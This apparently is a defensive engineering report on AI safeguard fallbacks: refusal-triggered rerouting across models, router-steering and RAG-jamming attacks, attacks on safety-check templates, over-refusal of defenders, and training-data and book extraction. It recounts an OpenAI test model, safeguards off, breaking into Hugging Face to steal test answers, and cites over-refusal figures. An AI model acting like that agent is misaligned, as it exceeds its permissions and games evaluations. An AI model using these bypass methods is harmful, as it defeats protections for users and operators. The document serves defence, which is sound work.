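Suppliers can charge for refusals, limit attempts, and look for patterns across an account, all of which make probing harder without misleading anyone. By September, Anthropic's measurements showed few false positives in the AI development category, so making the safeguard visible doesn't seem to have led to lasting over-blocking there.

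In September 2025, ChatGPT's safety routing applied to individual messages, and the service would name the model in use if asked. The Decoder reported that users otherwise received no notice. Disclosing the model on request is better than denying the switch, but few people will ask about something they have no reason to suspect. The shop's assistant should say when a different model has answered, and keep the details of what triggered the change in its internal log.

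### How often requests fall back

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many messages, so the share of requests that triggered them was probably lower. The company had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests because the alternative was to delay the release.

Biology was the most obvious case, because the classifiers initially blocked almost every question about it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

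In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted biology from restricted biology, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly stay with Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The 85% figure comes from the company's own tests and measures only how often the classifier fires, not how many harmful requests get past it.

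The fallback rate can rise as well as fall. After the Amazon report in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A team that uses the June rate as its baseline in August, or the reverse, will misread its alarms. The supplier's announcements belong in the monitoring notes next to the graph.

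Reducing false refusals also makes those an attacker triggers easier to detect. If a service normally sees 100 false refusals a day, 30 more from an attacker might look like ordinary variation. If the supplier cuts the false refusals to 15, the same 30 would triple the daily total.

### Charging for refusals

Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to discourage probing. As of September 2026, the charge covers refusals in the categories of biology, building competing AI models and extracting reasoning, but not cyber refusals, refusals in the general category or refusals without a category. Anthropic says the charged categories are those where it measures few false positives. This is sensible because a charge on a category with many false positives would mostly fall on honest users.

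At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a refused message of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, costs one cent, and 10,000 such messages cost $100, which won't stop a well-funded attacker. Refusals late in a long agent session cost much more. At 200,000 tokens each, ignoring discounts for stored text, 10,000 refusals would cost $20,000. Charging for refusals makes it expensive to probe with long conversations, but short probes stay cheap, so limits on how many requests an account may send matter more for short probes. Refused requests count towards these limits whether or not Anthropic charges for them.

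The shop holds the account, so it pays if its customers probe the assistant. It should therefore count charged refusals for each customer and rate-limit anyone who causes an unusually high number.

### Resending a refusal until some model accepts it

Some gateways can keep a list of models from several suppliers and try each in turn until one answers. This is a sound way to handle an outage, but it becomes dangerous if the gateway treats a refusal as a failed attempt, because it then passes the refused request to other models until one complies.

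A chain like this can be less safe than any model in it. Suppose each of three models refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests. If all three miss the same 5%, the chain also answers 5%. If their misses are independent, it answers every request that at least one of them misses:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Real models probably fall somewhere in between, since they share much of their training data and have similar rules. The second and third models still don't make the chain any safer, however good they are.

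Developers may not notice the problem, because the same arithmetic also makes wrongful refusals rarer. If each model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, the chain wrongly refuses about 0.001%. The service looks better because complaints about refusals nearly disappear, and users whose harmful requests go through don't report them.

Each supplier also receives a single odd request instead of a series, so an account-level check like OpenAI's has less data to use. Only the gateway receives the whole series, so it should count each customer's refusals across all suppliers.

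Unlike such a chain, Anthropic's design treats refusals and faults separately, limits which models can receive a refused request, and leaves some refusals final. The shop can copy this with two lists in its gateway settings. A request may go to any approved backup after an outage or a rate limit, but after a refusal it may go only to a model the team has approved for that category of refusal, and only once. If the refusal has no category, or the category has no approved model, the customer gets a polite fixed message. These rules may miss refusals that a model writes as ordinary text, so the shop has to include those in the classifier or sampling it already uses to count refusals.

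### How routers choose a model

A router chooses a model before any model has refused the request. Most routers do this to save money, keeping the expensive model for requests that need it.

One common router design gives each request a score between 0 and 1. The developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, one from a strong model and one from a cheap model, along with judgements of which was better. They train a small classifier on these pairs to estimate, from the question alone, how likely the strong model's answer is to be better. The router compares this estimate with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a question about opening hours that scores 0.1 goes to the cheap model and a disputed refund that scores 0.8 goes to the strong one. Raising the threshold sends more requests to the cheap model and lowers the bill.

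The score estimates how much the choice of model will affect the quality of the answer, not how much harm the request could do. So a short, plainly worded request for something dangerous can score low and go to the cheap model, which may also have the weaker safeguards.

A router can instead score risk, as ChatGPT's safety routing does, and send requests on some topics to a more careful model. The customer's wording can influence either kind of score.

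### What studies found about steering routers

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could construct a short piece of text that made a router choose the strong model when added to almost any request. This worked on open-source and commercial routers, including ones whose internals the researchers could not see, and it did not make the answers worse. The attack raises the operator's costs and gives the attacker better answers for the price of cheap ones. It also shows that the text of a request can control the router's decision, though the attack does not by itself send requests to a weaker model.

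The researchers also tested rejecting requests that contain unnatural text, but an attacker could make the added text natural enough to pass. Monitoring each customer's requests over time is more promising. If one customer's requests go to the expensive model far more often than everyone else's, the operator can raise that customer's threshold or set a spending limit without having to recognise the added text.

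A router can also make unsafe choices without any special text. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, EACL, 2026) sorted requests by type and recorded where five routers sent them. One router sent all coding and mathematics questions, even easy ones, to the strongest model, and sent jailbreak attempts, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards, to weaker models. It seemed to react more to the type of request than to its difficulty. This router may not be typical, and a less capable model sometimes refuses more. Operators can check their own router by sending it known harmful requests and recording which model receives each one.

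Adversa AI reported in 2025 that users could word a request so that GPT-5's router sent it to a weaker model. The firm could not see which model the router chose, so it inferred this from the replies.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) sorts attacks on routers by the attacker's goal: higher costs for the operator, worse answers for users, or a way around the safeguards. The routing systems in the study were most vulnerable to attacks that raised costs. The study also presents a detector that converts each request into numbers representing its content and looks for the pattern left by steering text. It detected known attacks with more than 99% accuracy and rarely interfered with legitimate requests.

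The detector is less useful in practice than that figure suggests. An attacker who knows about it can look for text that avoids it, as Shafran and colleagues did with the filter for unnatural text. When attacks are rare, most alarms will also be false. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them tampered with, and the detector is right 99% of the time on both kinds, it will catch about ten attacks and flag about 100 legitimate messages. The detector is also designed to find text added to steer the router, so it would not flag a plainly worded harmful request that the router sends to a weak model without being steered.

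The response to an alarm should therefore cause honest customers very little trouble. The gateway can ignore the router's score for that message and send it to a fixed default model that meets all the shop's safety requirements. An attacker who sets off the detector then always gets the same model, and a customer who sets it off by accident probably won't notice.

### Rules for choosing the model

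The most useful protection is to apply the same minimum checks to every model the system can reach, using shared checks at the gateway and the refund tool. The models' built-in safeguards will still differ between suppliers, so the team should bypass the router, send the same set of harmful requests to each model, and remove any model that does much worse than the rest. A stronger model may need further checks of its own, as Sol and Fable 5 do. A single fault can disable the shared checks for every model at once, so it matters more whether they fail open or closed.

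Some topics also need a minimum model, meaning one that did well enough in tests on that topic, whatever its size or price. Refunds need a model that resists manipulation, and a customer in distress needs the model that handled such conversations best. Questions about dangerous biology may need a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Where possible, the shop should determine the topic from facts the customer can't reword, such as whether the conversation has access to the refund tool. If the shop needs a classifier to recognise the topic, the classifier should only be able to add requirements. Then a wrong classification, whether accidental or caused by the customer, can make an answer unnecessarily careful but can't remove a protection.

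A customer's wording should never lower protection. If a customer asks for a quicker or simpler reply, the router may choose a faster model, provided that the model meets the minimum standard for the topic. The request should not change which checks run or what the tools may do. The same applies to text in an uploaded document or on a web page. An offer of a faster model, like OpenAI's button, meets this rule if that model has passed tests on the kind of request that caused the delay.

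The rule has to hold across a whole conversation. If a message about a refund leads to a refusal, the next message should not return the customer to the ordinary settings just because it mentions opening hours. The shop needs its own record of the raised protection, because Anthropic's feature for keeping a conversation on the fallback model is designed to save money, lasts about an hour and sometimes fails to apply. A time limit or a member of staff can end the protection, so that a customer the classifier misjudged is not stuck with it permanently.

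## Refusals that an attacker provokes or learns from

A refusal can harm someone other than the person who caused it. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether a certain kettle leaks, and the assistant looks up five customer reviews before answering. A seller who wants to hide complaints could plant a review that makes the assistant decline, so the customer would learn only that it can't help.

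A provoked refusal is harder to notice than a false answer. A customer could check a false claim about the kettle against other sources, but a refusal contains no claim to check, and people are used to chatbots declining harmless questions.

### One document that blocks an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds the documents closest to a question and has a model answer from them. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that a single planted document could make such a system decline to answer. They called this attack jamming.

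The researchers assumed an attacker who could add and edit one document, query the system, and predict the exact wording of the victim's question. The last assumption suits standard questionnaires better than free conversation. They tested six fairly small open models on two collections, one of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and one of 8.8 million web documents, with 100 questions for each collection. The system retrieved five documents per question. They counted a question as jammed only if the system answered it without the planted document and declined to answer with it.

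The attack jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending mainly on the model and the collection. The system never retrieved the planted documents for unrelated questions, so the rest of the service worked normally.

The study does not show whether larger models resist jamming better. Documents made for the small models jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger ones, but such documents also transferred poorly between small models, jamming at most 19%. When the researchers targeted three larger models directly, using only ten questions per model, they jammed 10% to 30% of the questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

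Shafran and colleagues compared three small models and found that the one a public benchmark ranked as most trustworthy was the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model that declines readily gives an attacker more to exploit. A team choosing a model should therefore measure how often one bad document makes it decline a harmless question.

The researchers also tried several defences:

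- **Filtering unnatural text.** The planted documents read so oddly that a filter separated them easily from ordinary ones. Attackers can write more natural text, as they did against a similar filter for routers.
- **Rewording the question.** This cut jamming to between 2% and 16%. It also cost the system answers to 5–14% of questions when there was no attack, though it gained answers to some others.
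- **Retrieving more documents.** With ten documents instead of three, jamming fell from 72% to 26% on one model, but only from 60% to 51% on another.
- **Training the model to ignore instructions inside documents.** The better of two methods cut jamming from 25–60% to 5–20% in a test with 20 questions. It may also make a model ignore some legitimate instructions.

The attack needed many rounds of editing the document and asking the question again. The shop can slow this down by holding edited reviews for a day before they reach the assistant and by limiting repeated questions. These measures won't stop an attacker who prepares the document on a stand-in system. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes such documents, which work on other models because the models have similar safety training. Sending the question to another supplier's model may therefore produce the same refusal,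 so removing the document is a better remedy. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) also studied attacks that use a model's safeguards to deny service.

### Keeping one document from blocking the rest

When a system gives the model all the retrieved documents at once, any one of them can spoil the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes RobustRAG, which splits the documents into groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so a bad document affects only its own group's answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

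The combining step needs a rule for refusals. If the shop's software declines whenever any group declines, the planted review still blocks the answer. The software should treat a refusal from one group as a missing answer, so the assistant can answer from the other four reviews. If every group declines, the question itself is probably the cause, and the assistant should decline.

Splitting works only when few of the documents are bad. *GuardRAG* (2026) tests defences against planted documents in general. In one setting, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 22–32% of the time with no defence, 24–30% with RobustRAG, and 0–12% with the paper's own method, which filters documents after retrieval. In another setting, attacks succeeded 23–40% of the time with no defence and 78–87% with a defence that tells the model to be sceptical of its documents. These tests did not single out refusals, so the exact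 figures may not apply to jamming, but they are a good reason to test a defence on the attack it is supposed to stop.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) combines two of these ideas by retrieving more documents than the model needs and then filtering them. *DenialRAG* (2026) points out that the five defences it tested, including RobustRAG, all act only after the planted document is in the collection. The shop can reduce the number of planted documents that get in by accepting only one review per purchase and keeping reviews out of the assistant's collection until they pass a check.

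That check should examine each document separately and store a verdict for each, so the assistant can leave out a review that failed and still use the others. Leaving documents out creates a new, smaller risk, because someone who can add text to a useful page, such as a comment, may get the whole page excluded. Essential documents such as the refund policy should therefore come from a source that only the shop can edit.

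### Making a safety check block other people

An attacker can also target the safety check instead of the model. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attacks on the prompt template, the fixed text that an application adds to each user's message. An attacker might change the template through a flaw in the user's software or persuade people to install a malicious one. The text the attacker inserts is short and need not look harmful, but it makes the check treat harmless messages as unsafe.

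The researchers tested the attack on general questions, mathematics, programming and reading tasks. When the attacker could inspect the internals of Llama Guard 3, an open safety check from Meta, the attack blocked over 97% of users' requests. An attacker who could only send it messages blocked between 51% and 87%, depending on where the attack text was placed. The attack blocked less than 16% of requests on GPT-4o. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the original Llama Guard, which suggests that its developers had worked harder on catching harmful text than on letting harmless text through.

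Two existing defences lowered the attack's success but left Llama Guard catching fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocking more than 10% of harmless ones. A better remedy is for the shop to protect the template by keeping it on its own server, where customers can't edit it, and regularly comparing it with a signed copy.

Zhang and colleagues advise users who see many failed requests to manually inspect the whole path a request takes. A quick first step is to send a plainly harmless message, such as a question about opening hours, with the template and then without it. If the check blocks only the version with the template, the template is the likely cause. Fixing the template is much safer than lowering the check's threshold for everyone.

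### Finding the source that caused a refusal

A targeted attack may not stand out in the total number of refusals. Suppose the shop's 10,000 daily messages normally produce 100 refusals, and 20 customers a day ask about the kettle. If the planted review blocks all 20, the total rises to 120, which could pass for ordinary variation. Counting refusals by retrieved document makes the attack much easier to spot, because the review appears in 20 refusals and no answers.

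Other reviews of the same kettle may also appear in those refusals. To find the cause, the software can rerun the question five times, leaving out a different review each time. If the model answers only when the third review is missing, that review is responsible. Doing this for every refusal would add 500 model calls a day, so the shop could run this test only for documents that appear in unusually many refusals.

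The software should first run the question with no documents. If the model refuses, the search should stop, because removing documents one by one could find a combination that gets a harmful request answered.

When the assistant leaves something out, it should tell the customer that it could not use one of the reviews, so the customer can read them directly. Staff need the document's identifier, its author and the kind of refusal so they can remove the planted review.

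### When the evidence itself looks harmful

People investigating an attack have to show a model the attacker's commands and malicious files, which a safety check may misclassify as a request for help with hacking.

In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker was an autonomous AI agent that entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

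Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials recorded in the log were not sent outside the company. Hugging Face did not name the suppliers that blocked it, so it is hard to know which safeguard was responsible.

A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and the model broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The attacking model therefore lacked the restrictions that hampered the investigators.

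A second incident was a breach that OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, announced on X in October 2026. The posts quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) cover the number of users affected and the exposure of their access keys, but do not describe a model refusing to help with the investigation. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the breach may have exposed keys to those three companies' models.

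### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help defenders. It examined 2,390 prompts, all with a legitimate defensive purpose, from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are approximate because they include vague answers that avoided useful detail, which software identified by their wording.

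The refusal rate varied widely by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused none of the requests to analyse logs, the task that the safeguards blocked at Hugging Face. The Hugging Face logs were full of real attack commands, so a team that tests its tools only on ordinary logs may wrongly conclude that the tools will also analyse logs from a real attack.

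Telling models that the work was authorised didn't help. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Some of this gap could come from differences between the tasks, so Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation from refused prompts and resubmitted them, which lowered the rate to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Still, there is some reason for a model not to rely on such statements, since attackers make them too.

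When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it or do the work by hand, but an automated agent may do neither and still report that it has finished. If the shop uses an agent to look for fraud in its logs, the most suspicious records could go unread because the model refuses to read them. Any record it refuses should go on a list of unexamined records that someone checks every day.

### Whether looser rules would help

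In *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that refusals make defenders lose time they can't recover, while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Bianco adds that freely available models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now gain little by accepting the restrictions. The essay recommends that defenders either track refusal rates and keep a fallback, or use a model that doesn't refuse security work. Bianco says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but doesn't estimate by how long.

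Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that such limits only make American companies less competitive. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions could drive security customers to Chinese suppliers.

But looser rules would also help attackers who use commercial models, and some do. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. One person used Claude Code to break into systems and steal data from 17 organisations over about three months, then to write ransom demands, some for more than half a million dollars. The attacker used Claude Code even though models with fewer restrictions were available. The case is less persuasive if Bianco is right that those models have since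 caught up, though attackers may still prefer a commercial product because it is easy to use.

Governments have also pushed for stricter safeguards. In June 2026 the US government blocked distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards, according to Forlini. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. That seems right, because the safeguards failed when they could not reliably tell who was asking, and removing them for everyone would not solve that problem.

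Access programmes for verified defenders address the problem more directly. A security team proves its identity and purpose in advance, and the supplier relaxes certain checks for that team's account. The permission rests on the supplier's verification instead of a sentence in the prompt. It can also be narrow, for example covering the analysis of malicious files but not attacks on live systems.

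Verification takes time, so a team has to apply before it needs the access. The supplier also has to protect the account, because anyone who steals the account's key could use its permission. The OpenCode breach shows that keys can leak when customers store them with other companies. A stolen key would be much less useful if it expired soon and worked only from the team's own network.

### What a refusal reveals

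A refusal gives information to whoever receives it. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, describes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". When a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping attackers blocks a request, the block can alert defenders to a real security problem. If a model reviews most of a program without trouble but its safeguards block the review of one part, that part may deserve a closer look.

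Models also refuse a lot of harmless security work, so a refusal suggests a flaw but doesn't prove one. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, 20 of which have a serious flaw. If the safeguards block requests about half of the flawed parts and 5% of the sound ones, they produce 10 useful refusals and 49 false ones. A blocked part then has about a 17% chance of being flawed, compared with 2% for a part chosen at random. The list of blocked parts is useful to a security team, but the team still has to check all 59 by other means.

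Attackers can also use refusals to look for weaknesses. A log of refused code reviews partly shows where a program may be weak, so a company should restrict access to it as it would to a list of unfixed flaws. Suppliers can watch for accounts that collect refusals on code they seem to have no reason to review.

Explaining a refusal, as Anthropic does by naming policy areas in its refusals, involves a similar trade-off. A vague message slows someone probing the safeguards, but it also keeps an honest customer from learning that a clearer receipt would solve the problem, and the shop's staff get more calls.

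The shop can tell the customer which item caused the problem and how to continue without it, and keep the exact rule, the score and the text that triggered the block in its internal log. Naming the item tells an attacker little, since anyone who planted a document can already test it by asking the assistant a question. If one account keeps making small changes to a refused request, the shop can stop giving explanations and offer to connect the user with a staff member instead.

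### Arranging a second route before an incident

Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an attack. The company had an advantage because hosting such models is its business. A smaller organisation may lack the hardware or staff, but it can arrange in advance for help from a security firm that has both.

The team should test this second model on evidence that contains real attack commands, saved from an earlier incident or an exercise. The test should measure how much of the evidence the model refuses to read and how much it gets wrong, because a model that never refuses can still misread a log.

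A model that refuses little may also follow instructions that the attacker left in the evidence. It should therefore work on copies of the evidence, without internet access or tools that can change anything. Only named security staff should be able to use it. If the shop's gateway could send it refused customer requests, any customer could reach the company's least restricted model by provoking a refusal.

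The commercial model is still useful for evidence it will accept, but much less so if the team sends records in large batches, because one refused record blocks the rest of its batch. If 1% of 17,000 records trigger a refusal and the team sends them in random batches of 100, about 63% of the batches will fail. If the team sends records one at a time, only about 170 will fail, which it can then send to the second model.

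The team should do this work from a separate account. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't risk having their account flagged in the middle of an incident. The shop has more to lose, because if the supplier suspended the shop's only account over suspicious-looking evidence, the assistant its customers use would shut down too.

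## When a system falls back to copying text word for word

Some faults make an AI system release text it should have withheld or changed. The model may recite passages it memorised in training, or the surrounding software may pass on a document it was supposed to redact, translate or summarise. These two faults have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### Memorised text from ChatGPT

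Language models memorise small parts of their training data. Once suppliers have trained them to hold conversations, the models rarely continue a web page or a book word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that this training hides the memorised text without removing it.

The researchers found that long repetition could push GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, out of its usual chat behaviour and into producing what looked like ordinary web text, some of which matched its training data exactly. To identify the copies, they searched nine terabytes of public text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

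For $200, the team recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9% contained details the model had memorised.

An ordinary test would have missed nearly all of this copying. When Nasr and colleagues gave the chat model the beginning of a passage it had already output, it continued the passage correctly in only 3.5% of cases. A related model with less chat training did so in 75%. They therefore recommend testing the underlying model as well as the chatbot, though usually only the supplier can test the underlying model.

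The team told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT then began flagging such requests as violations of its terms. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*, however, found no such rule in OpenAI's written usage policies. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that OpenAI had added a filter by November and widened it on 29 January 2024, five days after Dropbox reported a gap.

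### Why repetition derails a model

When a model writes the next word, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each earlier token gets. Models give the first token of a text unusually high attention, which helps them write fluently. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the repeated-token failure to this high attention.

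In the open model studied most closely, an early layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in a later layer amplify the mark. The early layer detects the first token because nothing comes before it. A long run of identical tokens produces almost the same signal in that layer, so it marks the repeated tokens too. They then draw attention away from the rest of the text, and the model stops performing its task.

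The researchers' patch holds one of these neurons at its normal value for every token after the first. In 13 of 15 benchmark comparisons, the patch changed the model's score by less than one percentage point, and the largest drop was 1.83 points. A patch like this treats the cause more directly than a filter for repetition, but only someone who can modify the model can apply it. Yona and colleagues say that the patch doesn't fully remove the weakness, and that they still don't know how the confusion leads to leaked training data.

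### What models do when they run out of facts

Models do not normally seem to produce memorised text when they are uncertain. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked open models for more facts than existed, for example 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The models usually gave correct answers first, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves. In longer texts, between inventing facts and repeating themselves exactly, they rephrased earlier sentences or followed a fixed pattern, which the researchers call degenerate text. The researchers looked for memorised passages and found none. They suspect that very unusual input, rather than a lack of knowledge, triggers such passages.

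Stronger models invented more and repeated less. On questions about people who did not exist, invented answers rose from about 15% in the smallest models to over 30% in larger ones. Adding randomness to the choice of words reduced repetition but increased invention. Telling chat models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

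Making up text is the more dangerous fallback because the result looks like a normal answer. If a customer of the online shop asks for ten reviews of a kettle that has only three, the assistant might make up the other seven. The software can prevent this by fetching the reviews itself and showing only those with a matching record.

Repetition is easier to detect automatically. Ivgi and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, while weaker models' biographies of obscure people fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. A gateway could calculate this score for each stretch of a reply and stop the reply when the score falls below a set threshold. ChatGPT's leaked text often followed a long run of repetition, so stopping early would have prevented much of the leak. The threshold needs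 testing on ordinary replies, because tables and lists repeat words legitimately.

### Books copied from newer models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards to start extracting text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from the other two.

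The measurements are conservative because the team counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. As a control, they tried to recover text from a novel published after the models were trained, and this failed as expected. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank the models by risk. The team notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and the procedure still worked on some systems when the 90-day waiting period ended.

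The experiments also show how automatic retries can weaken safeguards. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later answered the same one. Gemini's safeguards sometimes returned an empty reply with a note about reciting copyrighted material, which poorly written software could mistake for a fault. A gateway should record both responses as refusals and not resend the request.

Fine-tuning, extra training on a developer's own examples, can also bring memorised text back. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models by undoing their chat training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three models on a writing task and reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning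 data. Some copied passages exceeded 460 words, whereas GPT-4o had copied at most 26 words in a row before fine-tuning.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes the 85–90% figure but accepts the long passages as genuine. Cooper, who also worked on the ChatGPT and book studies, objects that the figure counts matches of only five words, which can easily occur by chance. The prompts also contained plot summaries that could reveal some of the wording. Liu and colleagues ran controls with unrelated books and concluded that chance explained little of the result.

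Their own breakdown partly supports Cooper's objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. The results for some books were much stronger, though, with runs of more than 50 words covering 69% of *Coraline*. A team that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat its tests for copying afterwards, even if the original model passed.

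Memorised text can also appear without an attack. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three open models with their complete training data. In three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much training text or more with no prompt as they did under deliberate extraction. Most of this text was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data. When the models were prompted with ordinary sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 under extraction.

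These models had no chat training, and the shop's assistant always receives fixed instructions, so an empty message is probably less risky for it. Still, a failed document reader can easily produce an empty message, and the gateway can reject one with almost no extra work.

### When a redaction step returns the original

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that helps outside researchers study patients' notes. A redaction step replaces names, dates of birth and record numbers with placeholders. A model run by another company then summarises the redacted note, and the researcher reads the summary.

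The redaction step takes in text and returns text, so the easiest way for a programmer to handle a failure is to return the original text. That is sensible for a spelling corrector, because a note with spelling mistakes is better than no note. But when redaction fails this way, the patient's name goes to the other company and perhaps to the researcher.

A redaction step that returns the original text when it fails is failing open. This can be harder to notice than a safety check that times out, because the next component can detect a missing verdict, but after a failed redaction it still receives text, just as it would if the redaction had worked.

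Several ordinary faults can trigger this fallback. The redaction service may time out on a long note or be unable to read a scanned letter. If a language model does the redacting, it may refuse a note that describes a violent injury. A researcher who can choose which notes to request could look for ones that make redaction fail. The hospital can mostly prevent this by splitting long notes into pieces and releasing a note only after it has redacted every piece.

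Microsoft documents a filter that could fail in a similar way. It removes the personal information it finds in a model's replies, but like the rest of Microsoft's filtering, it lets text through unfiltered when it fails. A hospital would therefore have to check for the error note before releasing each reply. It would also need to redact notes separately before sending them to the model, because the filter examines only what the model writes.

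Other rewriting steps can fail in the same way. If the shop translates messages into English before its safety check reads them, a failed translation could send a message in Polish to a check that the shop has tested only in English. If the shop has one model summarise web pages so that its main assistant never reads them directly, a failed summary could pass the whole page to the assistant, including any instructions an attacker planted there.

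### Detecting a step that did nothing

The simplest test is to compare the output with the input and raise an alarm if they are identical. This works for translation from Polish to English, where nearly every sentence should change, but less well for redaction, because some notes contain nothing to redact.

Suppose the hospital processes 2,000 notes a day. Of these, 100 contain no personal details, and the step fails on another 10 and returns them unchanged. The comparison flags all 110 notes, but only 9% of them are failures, so staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

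The redaction step should report whether it removed some details, finished and found none, or did not finish. The report should also list the position of each change so that ordinary code can confirm the text changed there. A missing or unreadable report counts as a failure.

As a second check, ordinary code can search the redacted note for the patient's name, date of birth and record number, which are already in the hospital's database. This catches a redaction step that did nothing or redacted only the first page. It can miss a misspelt name or a relative's phone number, and a rare illness combined with a small town may identify someone even when every name is gone.

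To check a summary, software can measure how much shorter it is than the original and find the longest passage the two share. A long shared passage suggests that the system copied the text instead of summarising it, although a good summary may also quote a diagnosis or a legal clause exactly. A good summary of a very short note may be almost identical to the original.

### Withholding text after a failed change

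Developers should decide in advance whether each change to a text is required or optional. If an optional change fails, the system can pass on the original, labelled as unchanged. If a required change fails, the system should withhold the text and retry once. If the retry also fails, it should send the text to someone who is allowed to read it.

The safest way to enforce this is to store originals and redacted notes separately. The component that sends notes outside the hospital should have access only to the redacted ones. Then, if redaction fails, that component has no copy of the note to send, even if the error handling has a bug. The redaction step should write to the redacted store only after it has finished and its output has passed the checks.

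Error messages can also expose the note, because many programs record the input that caused a fault. A failed redaction could copy the whole note into a log that many engineers can read. The log should contain the note's reference number and the type of fault, but none of the note's text.

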